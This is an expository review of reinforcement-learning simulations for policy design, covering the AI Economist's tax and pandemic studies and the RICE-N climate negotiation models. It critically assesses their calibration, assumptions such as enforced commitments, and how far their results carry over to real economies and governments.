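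Zheng and colleagues built an economy of 100 agents that fits these assumptions. Each agent chooses its hours of work, l, and its utility is its after-tax income minus 0.0005 × l^3.5. An agent with hourly wage ν does best when its after-tax wage equals the burden of one more hour, or (1 − τ)ν = 0.00175 × l^2.5. Its hours are then proportional to (1 − τ)^0.4, so the elasticity is about 0.4 by construction. The planner was not given this elasticity, but it learned a tax schedule very close to Saez's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

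The match is good evidence that the learning procedure works in a simple case. Testing against a known answer is valuable because, as Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, such algorithms can settle on inferior solutions without any visible sign. The match is not evidence that the agents resemble taxpayers, since the same invented preferences determine both the formula's answer and the planner's.

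### Gains in the larger world

Saez's formula does not account for trade, or for decisions that stretch over several years. In the house-building world, the learned taxes did better than the formula on both measures of welfare:

| Version | Agents | Gain in equality × productivity | Gain in welfare weighted towards the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 16% | |
| 2021 and 2022 | 4 | over 12% | over 8% |
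| 2021 and 2022 | 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

The 2021 comparison was fairer because it used the elasticity that made the formula perform best in each world. In 2020 the researchers had estimated the elasticity from past incomes and tax rates in the simulation. Zheng and colleagues found in 2021 that a standard estimate of this kind gave about 0.87, but that welfare was highest when they used a value of about 3. With the G and a of the example above, the formula gives a best rate of 31% at an elasticity of 0.87 and 12% at an elasticity of 3. Skills and effort costs also changed between the versions, so the stronger baseline may not be the only reason the gain fell from 16% to 12%.

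Trade explains much of the mismatch. A higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applied directly only to the most skilled agent, which responded by building less and buying less wood and stone. The price of materials fell, which reduced the income of the two least skilled agents, whose incomes were far below that bracket. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income.

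The agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 coins in total. If it earns nothing in one year and 200 coins in the other, it pays 80. High earners in the simulation learned to alternate in this way under schedules with lower rates at the top, but not under the US schedule, where rates rise with income. The learned taxes still outperformed the alternatives.

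The gains are therefore real within the simulation, but they measure how much worse a tax formula designed for a static economy performs in a changing one. A tax expert who knew the simulation's rules might also have improved on the formula.

The learned tax schedules depend heavily on the map, which would trouble a finance ministry. Repeated training in the same world, with the same measure of welfare, produced similar schedules, with a median distance of 0.15 between them. Between different settings, the median distance was 0.57. In one layout, where water divides the map, whether tax rates were higher on high or low incomes depended on which agents started on the richer side. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts well, and say that the schedules have no intuitive explanation. But a method that adapts closely to a simulated world will also adapt to its designers'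 errors, and no one has matched the position of the wood and stone to anything in a real economy.

The other concern is the level of the rates. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by Parkes of the original team, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that the original study's planner set marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for lower incomes. They doubt that governments would consider such a schedule, and they suspect that simulated agents and people respond differently to taxes, because people use rules of thumb and, for example, mind losses more than they enjoy gains.

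### Trials with people

The 2020 paper also tested the taxes on people, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Groups of four participants in the United States controlled the agents on the same map. Each session had four five-minute rounds in random order, one each under no tax, the US schedule, Saez's formula and a learned tax. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their after-tax coins and their effort. In one batch, 58 people played 57 rounds, and in another, 57 people played 68 rounds.

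Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game for human players. They removed trading because none of the trading screens they tried was easy enough to use. Moving and gathering no longer took effort, and building took 50% more. The learned tax was a fixed schedule called "Camelback", chosen from several that had done well in simulation. In the main experiments, the planner could change its rates each year. People also earned less than the trained agents, so they divided all the income thresholds by three.

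In the first batch, the Camelback schedule scored significantly higher than no tax on equality times productivity, but about the same as Saez's formula and the US schedule. The 16% advantage over Saez's formula therefore did not carry over to people. In the second batch, the Camelback schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives on welfare weighted towards poorer players. A learned tax did, however, work acceptably on players it had not been trained on.

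Removing trade matters more than the researchers' summary suggests. In simulation, part of the learned tax's advantage came from encouraging the skilled builder to buy materials from the others. Without trade, the experiment could not test this main explanation for the gains. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 rounds because total output was below 1,000 coins, which they attributed to connection problems and players who did not take part properly. But a tax that discouraged work would also lower output, so dropping these rounds may have hidden some of the effect they wanted to measure.

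Some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents did not do. This is the kind of selfish behaviour studied in social-dilemma research. The researchers think the lack of trade was partly responsible, since an agent that can sell to its neighbours has less reason to shut them out.

### The claim to escape the Lucas critique

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt whenever the tax changes. They have a point, since a model fitted to incomes under the US schedule would show no tax avoidance by shifting income between years, and would not predict it if a government introduced lower rates at the top. The learning agents discovered it by themselves. The researchers also defend the assumption that taxpayers are rational, arguing that much is at stake and people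 face the same decision every year.

But the critique still applies to what the modeller fixes, including, here, what the agents want and what they can do. Nobody estimated η, which is set to 0.23, from the choices of real taxpayers. If it were 0.5, an extra coin would be worth about 0.03 units to an agent with 1,000 coins, and a house paying 22 coins would be worth 0.7 units. Even the skilled agent would have stopped building long before it became that rich, and the best tax would probably be different.

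Unlike people, the agents also cannot hide income from the government, train for a better-paid job or leave the country. Training therefore does not penalize the planner for setting tax rates that would lead people to do these things.

### A pandemic simulation fitted to data

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) applies the framework to COVID-19. The learning actors are the federal government and 51 governors, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C. Each governor sets the strictness of the state's restrictions on a ten-point scale and can change it at most once every 28 days. Every 90 days the federal government sets a direct payment to residents, from nothing to about $55 per person per day.

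The infection model divides each state's population into people who can still catch the disease (S), infected people (I), recovered people and vaccinated people. Daily new infections equal β × S × I / n, where n is the population. The transmission rate β falls linearly as restrictions tighten, after a 29-day delay. One in 14 infected people leaves the infected group each day, and 2% of those who leave die. When almost everyone can still catch the disease and β is 0.10, each case leads to about 1.4 others (0.10 × 14) and the epidemic grows. Restrictions that lower β to 0.06 reduce this to 0.84 others per case, so the epidemic shrinks.

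A second model predicts unemployment from past changes in restrictions, whose effects fade over time. Each employed person produces about $321 a day. At normal unemployment, this makes the simulated country's output match 2019 US GDP.

Trott and colleagues fitted both models to data through November 2020 and used December to choose settings that the fitting itself could not determine. They then compared the simulation with records up to the end of April 2021, giving it the restrictions that the states actually imposed. The share of the variation that it accounted for was as follows:

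| | Unemployment | Deaths per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (used for calibration) | 80% | 39% |
| January–April 2021 | 54% | 35% |

The national curves look close to the real ones, and this is a much stronger test than anything in the tax study. Still, almost two-thirds of the variation in deaths remains unexplained. The test was also not entirely out of sample, because the researchers set the start and speed of vaccination to match what happened in 2021. They estimated infections from deaths, using the assumed death rate of 2%, because they had no direct count. If the true rate were 1%, the same number of deaths would mean twice as many past infections and fewer people left to infect.

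The learned rules imposed stricter restrictions than the real ones at the start of the pandemic and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, this led to considerably fewer deaths but higher unemployment on average. Federal welfare rose by 4.7%, and 33 of the 51 states gained. Direct payments fell from $630 billion to an average of $35 billion, or from about $1,900 to about $100 per resident.

Unlike the tax schedules, the pandemic rules are fairly easy to understand, because the researchers limited them to a simple formula. Restrictions tighten as infections rise and loosen as more people recover or get vaccinated. They also loosen strongly as time passes, whatever the state of the epidemic. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might want to remove this time effect. Vaccines arrive on the same day in every run of the simulation, so a rule that depends on the date can do well there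 but badly in a pandemic where nobody knows when a vaccine will come.

The low payments follow largely from how the model is built. A state's economic index is 2 − 1/x, where x is its output, including federal payments, as a share of normal output. A fall in x from 100% to 90% lowers the index by 0.11, and a further fall to 80% lowers it by another 0.14. A payment raises x, so further job losses lower the index by less, and the governor may then accept stricter restrictions. Those restrictions are the only benefit the federal government can get from a payment, since its own index includes the cost of borrowing the money. The model treats everyone in a state alike, so it leaves out the benefit of keeping a family that has lost its income out of poverty. The $35 billion figure therefore doesn't show that most of the real relief was wasted.

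The Lucas critique applies fully to this simulation because the governors learn, but the residents respond to restrictions exactly as they did in 2020. For example, Trott and colleagues note that people may tire of strict rules after a long period and obey a second round less. They also acknowledge that the fitted links between restrictions, infection and unemployment may be partly coincidental, and that the learned rules lead to situations for which there are no data.

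### Weights inferred from what governments did

Welfare in the pandemic simulation is a weighted sum:

F = αH + (1 − α)E

H is a health index based on deaths, and E is the rescaled economic index. Under the loosest restrictions, H is 0 and E is 1, and under the strictest, H is 1 and E is 0. The weight α measures how much a government cares about health relative to the economy. No government has published such a number, so Trott and colleagues inferred it by assuming that each government's actual decisions served its priorities as well as possible.

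The researchers first ran the simulation with the real restrictions to get a state's H and E. They then assumed that the best available combinations lie on a curve E = (1 − H)^x that passes through this point, and chose the α that makes this point the best one on the curve. For example, if a state ended up with H = 0.6 and E = 0.7, x is about 0.39. The point is the best on the curve if α/(1 − α) = x × E/(1 − H), which is about 0.68, so α is about 0.41. The researchers would conclude that this state gave health 41% of the weight.

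This makes the comparison fairer in one respect. If the researchers had picked a high weight on health, the learned rules would have scored well just because they were optimized for a goal that the governments did not share. But the method also treats mistakes as preferences. A governor who badly wanted to prevent deaths but acted too late would have a low H, so the researchers would infer that this governor cared little about health and train the rules to give it little weight too.

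The results also conflict with the assumption behind the weights, that the real decisions were the best available. The learned rules beat those decisions at the federal level, so the assumed curve was not the true limit even inside the simulation, and weights based on it may be wrong. The researchers also inferred the weights from outcomes in 2020 but measured welfare up to April 2021, when vaccines had changed the situation. The 4.7% is therefore not a reliable measure of how far governments fell short of their own goals.

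When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight the federal government placed on health relative to the economy, its average payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. They say future users of such a system should decide on priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

The learned rules also had the benefit of hindsight. They start in March 2020, but the researchers trained them in a simulation fitted to the whole of 2020. Real governors had to decide without knowing how quickly the disease spread or how much restrictions would help. Trott and colleagues argue that the later data stand in for the scientific estimates and past experience that a government might have in another pandemic. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the comparison still cannot show what AI advice would have achieved in March 2020.

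### The dilemma that the simulation leaves out

In the pandemic simulation by Trott and colleagues, each state has its own separate epidemic. The model includes no infections between states, whether through neighbouring towns or by air, and one state's restrictions have no direct effect on another's deaths or unemployment. The simulation therefore leaves out the social dilemma that a pandemic seems to pose for states. In that dilemma, each state gains by keeping its businesses open while its neighbours control the disease, but if every state does this, infections spread everywhere.

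The model includes a trade-off between health and income within each state, and a conflict between the states and the federal government. States benefit from federal payments but do not count the cost of borrowing, while the federal government wants to pay only as much as it needs to influence them. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. If infections did cross state lines, strict rules in one state would also protect its neighbours, giving the federal government another reason to pay for them. The best level of payments might then be well above $35 billion.

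The simulation also leaves out the dilemmas that residents face, such as whether to stay at home when they feel slightly ill, because it does not model them as individuals who make choices.

### How far the sensitivity test goes

To test whether calibration errors would change their results, Trott and colleagues varied restrictions' effect on infection by up to 15% in either direction and their effect on unemployment by up to 50%, without retraining the learned rules. These rules still produced higher federal welfare than the real ones in most combinations, but lost their advantage when both effects changed strongly.

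The range of error allowed for infection is narrow. In the earlier example, restrictions lowered β from 0.10 to 0.06. If their effect were 15% weaker, β would be 0.066 and each case would lead to 0.92 others, so the epidemic would still shrink. If it were 50% weaker, which is the error allowed for unemployment, each case would lead to 1.12 others and the epidemic would grow.

The comparison also favours the learned rules because they respond to infections and unemployment in the altered simulation, while the real restrictions stay fixed. Governors would surely have reacted if deaths had risen faster. The rest of the model also stays the same, including the closed state borders, the single variant of the virus and the full immunity of vaccinated people. A robustness audit would have to change some of these assumptions too.

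Trott and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not endorse using its rules in real policymaking. The tax researchers also say their schedules are not ready for use. This caution fits the evidence better than the pandemic paper's claim that the framework has "strong potential for real-world policy design". The framework can search many rules, but the simulations are not yet accurate enough to show which ones a government should adopt.

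### Later tax simulators

More recent simulators improve on parts of the original tax world. TaxAI, the tax model that Evans and colleagues used, builds on the Bewley–Aiyagari model, a standard model in which households save to protect themselves against uncertain income. Their planner sets an average income tax rate and a number for how steeply rates rise with income. This is far easier to explain to voters than seven separate rates, and it rules out a schedule that goes up and down like Camelback. But they compared the planner with an economy that had no tax, which is easier to beat than Saez's formula.

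*LLM Economist* (2025) improves the calibration of the population. It draws its taxpayers from census-based statistics on income and demographics, gives each one a written persona for a language model to act out, and searches for better rates within the US tax brackets. The mix of taxpayers is therefore realistic, but their response to a higher rate still comes from the language model, not from the census. *TaxAgent* (2025) also replaces fixed rules of behaviour with LLM agents and adjusts the tax as they respond. A persona's layout alone has been found to change how such agents behave, which could affect the results of both approaches.

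Other researchers have kept the original simulated world and worked on the planner. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) again uses four agents on a 25-by-25 map, with a new tax schedule every 100 steps. Results in this world can show that one planner learns better than another, but they teach us nothing new about taxpayers. Rawat concludes that reinforcement learning depends on accurate simulators for its successes, but improving the planner does not make the simulator more accurate.

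A more useful test would use a tax reform that has already happened. Researchers could train simulated taxpayers under the old rates, switch to the new ones, and compare the change in simulated incomes with the change in tax records. This would directly test the response to a tax, which matching Saez's formula or producing a realistic spread of incomes does not.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem in designing a tax that no country has tried. To design a good rule, researchers need a good model of how people respond to it, but to build that model they need data on people living under the rule. They can start with a rough rule, collect people's choices under it, use those choices to train a better rule, and repeat. Researchers have done this in small games where people share a common fund, but it would be much harder to do with an entire tax system.

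## Climate negotiations between learning agents in RICE-N

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. The AI Economist's pandemic simulation left out this kind of dilemma because it gave each state a separate epidemic. Stephan Zheng and Sunil Srinivasa, who worked on that simulation, later helped build RICE-N, in which learning agents represent regions of the world and negotiate over emissions. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses RICE-N to compare rules for these negotiations.

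RICE-N is an integrated assessment model, which joins a simple climate model to a model of the economy. It builds on DICE and RICE, two models that the economist William Nordhaus and his collaborators have developed since the early 1990s.

### How DICE and RICE get their numbers

DICE treats the world as one economy with one decision-maker. Capital and labour produce output, output causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later output. In each period, the decision-maker chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions, aiming to make people as well off as possible over several centuries. RICE divides the world into regions, each with its own output, emissions and climate damage.

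In the 2016 version of DICE, the economy follows two equations:

gross output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

net output = gross output × (1 − abatement cost − damage)

K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. The starting values of capital and population come from official statistics, and Nordhaus set A so that output in the first year equals recorded world output. The exponent 0.3 is roughly the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

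Abatement cost is the share of output spent on cutting emissions. For 2015 it is 0.074 × μ^2.6, where μ is the fraction of emissions cut. The 0.074 comes from the assumed price of a "backstop", a technology that could replace the last fossil fuels at $550 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The world emitted about 0.35 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of output, which would cost 19 cents to avoid at the backstop price. Dividing by 2.6 accounts for earlier cuts being cheaper than the last one, and gives about 7.4 cents. Cutting half of all emissions therefore costs 1.2% of output, while cutting all of them costs 7.4%.

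Because damage comes decades after the emissions that cause it, the result depends heavily on the discount rate:

r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts people's welfare merely because it lies in the future, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Nordhaus used 1.5% for ρ and 1.45 for η, chosen so that the model's interest rate resembles investors' returns. With growth of 2%, r is 4.4%. The *Stern Review*, which the British government published in 2006, used 0.1% for ρ and 1 for η, mainly on the ethical ground that future people matter as much as present ones. With the same growth, r is 2.1%. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth about $1.35 today at the first rate and $12.50 at the second, and climate data cannot determine which rate is right.

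### The loss at 3°C under two damage functions

A damage function converts warming into lost output. In DICE-2016, warming of T°C reduces world output by a fraction equal to 0.00236 × T². Nordhaus fitted this curve to published estimates of climate damage and added 25% for effects those estimates left out. At 3°C, the loss is 0.00236 × 9, or 2.1% of world output.

In 2012 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a function that rises much faster at high temperatures:

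loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

At 3°C the two terms in T are 0.0215 and 0.0085, so the loss is 1 − 1/1.030, or 2.9%. The functions differ little at this point but diverge soon after it:

| Warming | DICE-2016 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

Weitzman chose the last term so that half of output would be lost at 6°C. That was a judgement, since nobody has observed a modern economy in such a climate. Data on past weather and income can help fit the top of the table, but the bottom depends on the formula the modeller picks.

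The choice of damage function matters for policy. When economists ran DICE-2023 with one that also includes the effects of weather elsewhere in the world, the model's optimal level of warming fell from 2.7°C to 1.7°C.

### Pindyck's and Madani's objections

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that integrated assessment models are "close to useless" for policy analysis. Modellers can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate, and in Pindyck's view they make up the damage function. The models also provide almost no information about a climate catastrophe, which may be the strongest reason to cut emissions. More fundamentally, Pindyck objected that precise-looking output makes people believe economists know more than they do.

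Modellers accept many of these criticisms but not the conclusion. John Weyant's *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) defends the models as a way to compare policies and find out which assumptions matter, rather than as a source of exact forecasts. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock's *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017) points out that regulators need some estimate of the harm from a tonne of emissions, and recommends improving the models instead of abandoning them.

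The reply works best for questions whose answer doesn't depend on the damage function, such as how to reach a fixed temperature target at the lowest cost. It is weaker for negotiations, because the damage function determines how much each region gains from an agreement.

Kaveh Madani's objection concerns the behaviour of governments. In *Modeling international climate change negotiations more responsibly* (2013), Madani re-examined 25 two-player games that other researchers had used to represent climate talks. Those researchers had mostly looked for Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. When Madani applied definitions of stability that give players more foresight, most of the dilemmas disappeared.

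Whether a model predicts that governments will cooperate depends on how far ahead the modeller assumes they look. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperating players each earn 3, and either could earn 4 by defecting. A player who expects the other to defect in response compares 3 with 1 instead, and goes on cooperating.

Using learning agents is one way to respond to Madani, because the modeller does not choose an equilibrium in advance. The modeller still decides the agents' objectives, what they can observe and how they learn, and these choices also affect whether they cooperate. Rawat notes that Zhang and colleagues do not commit to a particular equilibrium as the outcome of learning in RICE-N.

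### What the regions choose

A run of RICE-N covers a century in five-year steps. At each step, every region chooses how much of its output to save, how far to cut emissions, how much to import from each of the other regions and what tariffs to charge. The climate equations then add up all regions' emissions and compute the temperature. A region's reward is the utility of consumption per person, and consumption combines domestic and imported goods.

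The designers fitted the structural parameters of the economy to World Bank data. The 27 regions in the 2022 public version have realistic ranges of population, capital and technology, but they are fictitious, so nobody can compare a region's choices with a real country's record.

All regions also share one discount factor, γ, which sets how much future rewards count. In repeated games, its value can determine whether an agreement survives. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and any breach ends cooperation for good. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + ..., while breaking it is worth 4 + γ + γ² + .... A player keeps the agreement only if γ is at least 1/3. A government that may lose the next election could have a discount factor below such a threshold while its neighbour's is above it, but RICE-N does not include such differences.

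The regions in RICE-N share the weights of a single neural network and act differently only because they receive different inputs. This makes training easier, but real negotiations involve governments with different habits and institutions, and the simulation has no data on those.

### An accepted proposal removes the option of doing less

The regions negotiate before they act, and Zhang and colleagues compare two protocols for these negotiations. In Bilateral Negotiation, each region sends every other region a proposal with the mitigation level it promises and the level it requests in return. The other region accepts or rejects the proposal. Each region must then mitigate at least as much as the highest level set for it in any accepted proposal.

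Each region chooses a mitigation level from 0 to 9. If a region accepts one proposal that requires level 4 and another that requires level 6, the program removes levels 0 to 5 from the region's choices, a technique known as action masking. The region must then choose level 6 or higher, so it cannot break its commitments.

RICE-N therefore assumes enforcement. Researchers can use it to study what governments might agree to if they were forced to keep their commitments, but no international authority can enforce commitments on emissions. Because regions in the simulation cannot break agreements, they also don't have to consider whether their partners will comply.

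Masking can produce ambitious climate policy without any learning. Suppose 27 regions act at random. Without negotiation, their average mitigation level is 4.5. With negotiation, if each region receives a request for a random level from each of the other 26 and accepts half of them by chance, its highest accepted request averages about 8.7, and the program makes it mitigate at least that much. This happens because each region receives many proposals and the highest one it accepts sets its minimum. A fall in temperature after negotiation is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to cooperate, unless researchers also report what untrained agents would have done.

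A 2023 critique of the simulator, also titled *AI4GCC* and written by the team behind one of the protocols, raised this problem early on. Its first point is that action masking inflates performance.

### Bilateral deals and the climate club

Zhang and colleagues' second protocol, Basic Club, adapts an idea from Nordhaus. Countries that want to cut emissions form a club and charge tariffs on goods from countries that do less. Wozny, Renting and colleagues introduced the protocol in *AI4GCC* (2023) as part of a competition built around the first version of RICE-N, and some of them later worked on the 2025 paper.

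Regions propose mitigation levels every five years and commit to the highest level they accept. Regions with the same commitment form a club. The club's minimum tariff on a less ambitious region is 10 minus that region's level. For example, a club at level 9 sets a tariff of at least 3 on a region at level 7 and at least 8 on a region at level 2. For regions that match or exceed the club's level, the same formula gives the maximum tariff.

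The European Union's carbon border tariff covers only goods whose production emits a lot of carbon. Wozny and colleagues prefer a tariff on all goods because customs officers would not have to work out how much carbon was emitted in making each product, which is costly and open to fraud. *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023), another competition entry, also puts an extra tariff on all imports from non-members, partly because a tariff on carbon content seemed hard to represent in the model.

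In the 2025 experiments, both Bilateral Negotiation and Basic Club significantly reduced warming compared with no negotiation. They caused a minor drop in production and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly. Rawat adds that the club sustained itself in the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested. The competition entry gives figures for the earlier version of the club:

| Protocol (2023 version) | Warming over a century |
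|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43°C |
| Basic Club, members may break their promises | 3.20°C |
| Basic Club, members cannot break their promises | 2.09°C |

The club lowers warming by 2.34°C when promises are unbreakable and by 1.23°C when members may break them, so almost half of its effect depends on the assumption that governments keep their promises. Wozny and colleagues nevertheless based their recommendations on the version with unbreakable promises. The version with defection gave the best balance between economic output and temperature, but they thought the damage function understated the harm from the extra degree of warming.

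The club's abatement costs fell unevenly across regions. In 40 runs of the version with defection, costs were higher in regions whose economies emitted more carbon per unit of output (a correlation of 0.94), and they tended to be slightly higher in regions with less capital. This is compatible with the 2025 finding that negotiation spreads costs more evenly, since a fairer division can still be hard on poor regions. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a uniform tariff can work as a carbon tax on developing regions unless those regions receive money or technology in return. The 2023 simulator did not include such transfers, so it could not test whether they help.

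### Tariffs that did not hurt and damage that hardly mattered

A climate club is supposed to work because countries want to avoid its tariffs. According to the 2023 critique, however, tariffs in that version of RICE-N did not affect the reward of the region that paid them, so agents that learn only from their reward had no incentive to avoid exclusion. The tariffs therefore cannot explain the fall from 4.43°C to 2.09°C, and the unbreakable promises are a more likely cause.

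This may also be why a harsher sanction tested by Wozny and colleagues did not improve on the simpler protocols. Under their rule, any region that defected once faced the maximum tariff for the rest of the simulation. If tariffs hurt regions in the simulation, the result would be evidence against harsh punishment, but it may only reflect a flaw in the program. The later version may have corrected this flaw, since Rawat describes its reward as based on consumption after foreign tariffs.

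Climate damage had little effect on rewards. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023), an assessment of the competition's simulator, found that negotiation reduced warming but also lowered the regions' total reward. Individual regions lost 0 to 20% of their utility. Maximum exports also fell almost to zero, and the researchers could not explain why.

These losses raise doubts about whether the simulated regions faced a social dilemma, since they were better off without the agreement by the simulator's own measure. A rough calculation shows how the damage function could produce this result. Suppose eliminating emissions lowers warming from 4°C to 2°C. Under DICE-2016's function, the world avoids losses of 2.8% of output, well below the initial abatement cost of 7.4%. Under Weitzman's function, it avoids 7.9%. The choice between published damage functions can therefore determine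 whether the same negotiation is a social dilemma or a deal that leaves everyone worse off. The calculation ignores timing and the falling price of clean energy, and smaller cuts could pay off under either function.

### A more detailed climate model

Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider RICE-N's climate module too simple, so they use CICERO-SCM, a model that computes global temperature from emissions of 40 gases and other pollutants. Its developers calibrated it to observations and to much larger climate models.

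The additional gases affect which policies look attractive. Methane warms the planet strongly but lasts only about a decade, while carbon dioxide persists for centuries. Closing coal plants reduces emissions of carbon dioxide but also of sulphur dioxide, which has a cooling effect, so warming can increase slightly at first. Agents that control only carbon dioxide never have to account for this.

The climate model CICERO-SCM takes about 0.4 seconds to simulate one year. Agents may need ten million steps of training, and the climate calculations alone would then take 46 days. Lassen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the model. They generated 20,000 possible emission paths, ran CICERO-SCM on each, and set aside 15% of the paths for a final test. The network's typical error was about 0.0004°C, and training the agents became more than 100 times faster.

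The designers also kept agents from pushing the network outside the range of its training data. The training paths varied the yearly growth of emissions by up to 7.5% in either direction, while agents could change it by at most 5%. Where training agents with the original model would take too long, the designers propose replaying the learned strategies in it and checking whether the network and the original model rank them in the same order.

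The validation is careful, but it compares the fast network with another climate model, CICERO-SCM. It shows that the network can replace CICERO-SCM but does not test whether the agents behave like governments. Without a way to negotiate, the agents in this environment cut emissions less than they would have under a simple coordinated plan.

Biswas and colleagues (2025) used a detailed climate model to study fairness between regions. Rawat describes their simulator, JUSTICE, as having 57 regions and rewarding them for a lower global temperature and higher world output. Biswas and colleagues trained agents under 100 weightings of these two goals, kept the strategies that no other strategy beat on both, and reported how equally each one treated the regions.

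This lets a reader see the trade-off between climate and output without accepting the modeller's weights. But every region receives the same team reward, so no region can gain at the others' expense. JUSTICE can help identify fair plans that a cooperative world might choose, but it leaves out the free-riding that makes such plans hard to agree on.

### Penalties for broken promises

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) adds negotiations to the CICERO-based environment. Its agents can break promises, and the researchers set the penalty for doing so. Experiments can therefore vary enforcement, which RICE-N assumes.

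Four identical agents represent the whole world from 2016 to 2085. Each year they propose levels of methane abatement to one another, accept or reject the proposals, and then choose their actions. An agent that does less than its highest accepted commitment pays a fixed penalty. Each agent has its own neural network, and the researchers trained the agents three times in each setting.

They first confirmed that the game contains an incentive to free-ride. With medium climate damage, if all four agents make the same moderate effort, each receives a reward of −21.78 (rewards are negative because they consist of costs). If one agent reduces its effort, it receives −21.69 and each of the others receives −21.87. The deviator gains only about 0.09, while the other three together lose about 0.27.

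The table gives the range across the three runs, all with medium climate damage. If all four agents made equal effort, the total reward would be −87.12 and warming would peak at 1.512°C.

| Penalty | Total reward before penalties | Peak warming | Average accepted mitigation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539–1.560°C | |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470–1.483°C | 0.11–0.68 |
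| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467–1.473°C | 0.19–0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467–1.476°C | 0.00–0.32 |

Non-binding agreements did little to prevent free-riding, and the agents still did worse than under equal effort. A low penalty improved the total, although agents broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. They broke none under the medium penalty. With the high penalty, no agent's average accepted commitment exceeded 0.32, and the worst run was almost as costly as those without penalties.

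Moll-Elsborg and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between enforcement and participation. Agents accepted less mitigation under the high penalty than under the medium one, which supports that reading, but peak warming did not rise. The agents must have cut emissions by more than they had promised, and the study does not explain why. The best of the three high-penalty runs also came close to the medium-penalty results, so the lower end of the range may come from a single unlucky run.

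High penalties probably deter the simulated agents from making promises because the agents try random actions while they learn, and so sometimes break promises by accident. An agent that always kept its promises would never incur the penalty. Suppose a commitment brings a benefit of 1, but an exploring agent fails to honour it 5% of the time. With a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the commitment is still worthwhile. With a penalty of 40, it is 2, so the agent learns to refuse. Governments can also fail by accident, for instance because of a recession or a change of leadership, and this may make them wary of strict treaties. But their risk of failure does not depend on a learning algorithm's exploration settings, so the penalty at which simulated agents stop making promises cannot guide the design of a real one.

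The damage term also makes cooperation more attractive. Damage in this environment grows with the fourth power of warming, rather than the square as in DICE, so lowering peak warming from 1.56°C to 1.47°C reduces damage at the peak by 21% instead of 11%. The researchers varied the level of damage but not the exponent. The agents also discount the future only slightly. Their discount factor is 0.999, and even if it applies at each of the three stages in a year, a loss 70 years away keeps 81% of its weight. It would keep 35% at the 1.5% rate DICE-2016 uses to discount future welfare.

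A smaller technical concern is that Lassen and colleagues trained their climate network on paths that end in 2075, while the later experiments run to 2085 and then look another 15 years ahead. Unless the researchers retrained the network, its accuracy after 2075 is unknown.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept that supports only qualitative conclusions. They note that real countries differ in income, damage and bargaining power, and that the Paris Agreement relies on public pledges and reputation instead of central penalties. In the simulation, the program imposes the penalty without harming anyone else. A government that punishes another with tariffs also raises prices for its own consumers, so it may choose not to impose them.

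### Testing the bargaining against past treaties

Researchers calibrate the climate and much of the economy in these models using records of temperature, output and population, and they can check a fast climate model against a slower one. They have not fitted any part of the bargaining to data, including how readily a simulated government accepts a proposal, how patient it is and how often it breaks its commitments. Better climate equations cannot make up for this, because the conclusions about clubs and penalties are mainly about bargaining.

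Researchers could test RICE-N against some historical data. They could give agents the economies, emissions and trade of real countries in 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, and train them without any later information. The agents would negotiate under rules like Kyoto's, which set targets only for developed countries. The researchers would then compare the agents' decisions to join, comply or leave with what governments did.

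The simulator would have to drop action masking, which stops agents from breaking their promises and so guarantees perfect compliance whatever they have learned. Agents would also need a way to leave the treaty or refuse to ratify it, since the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

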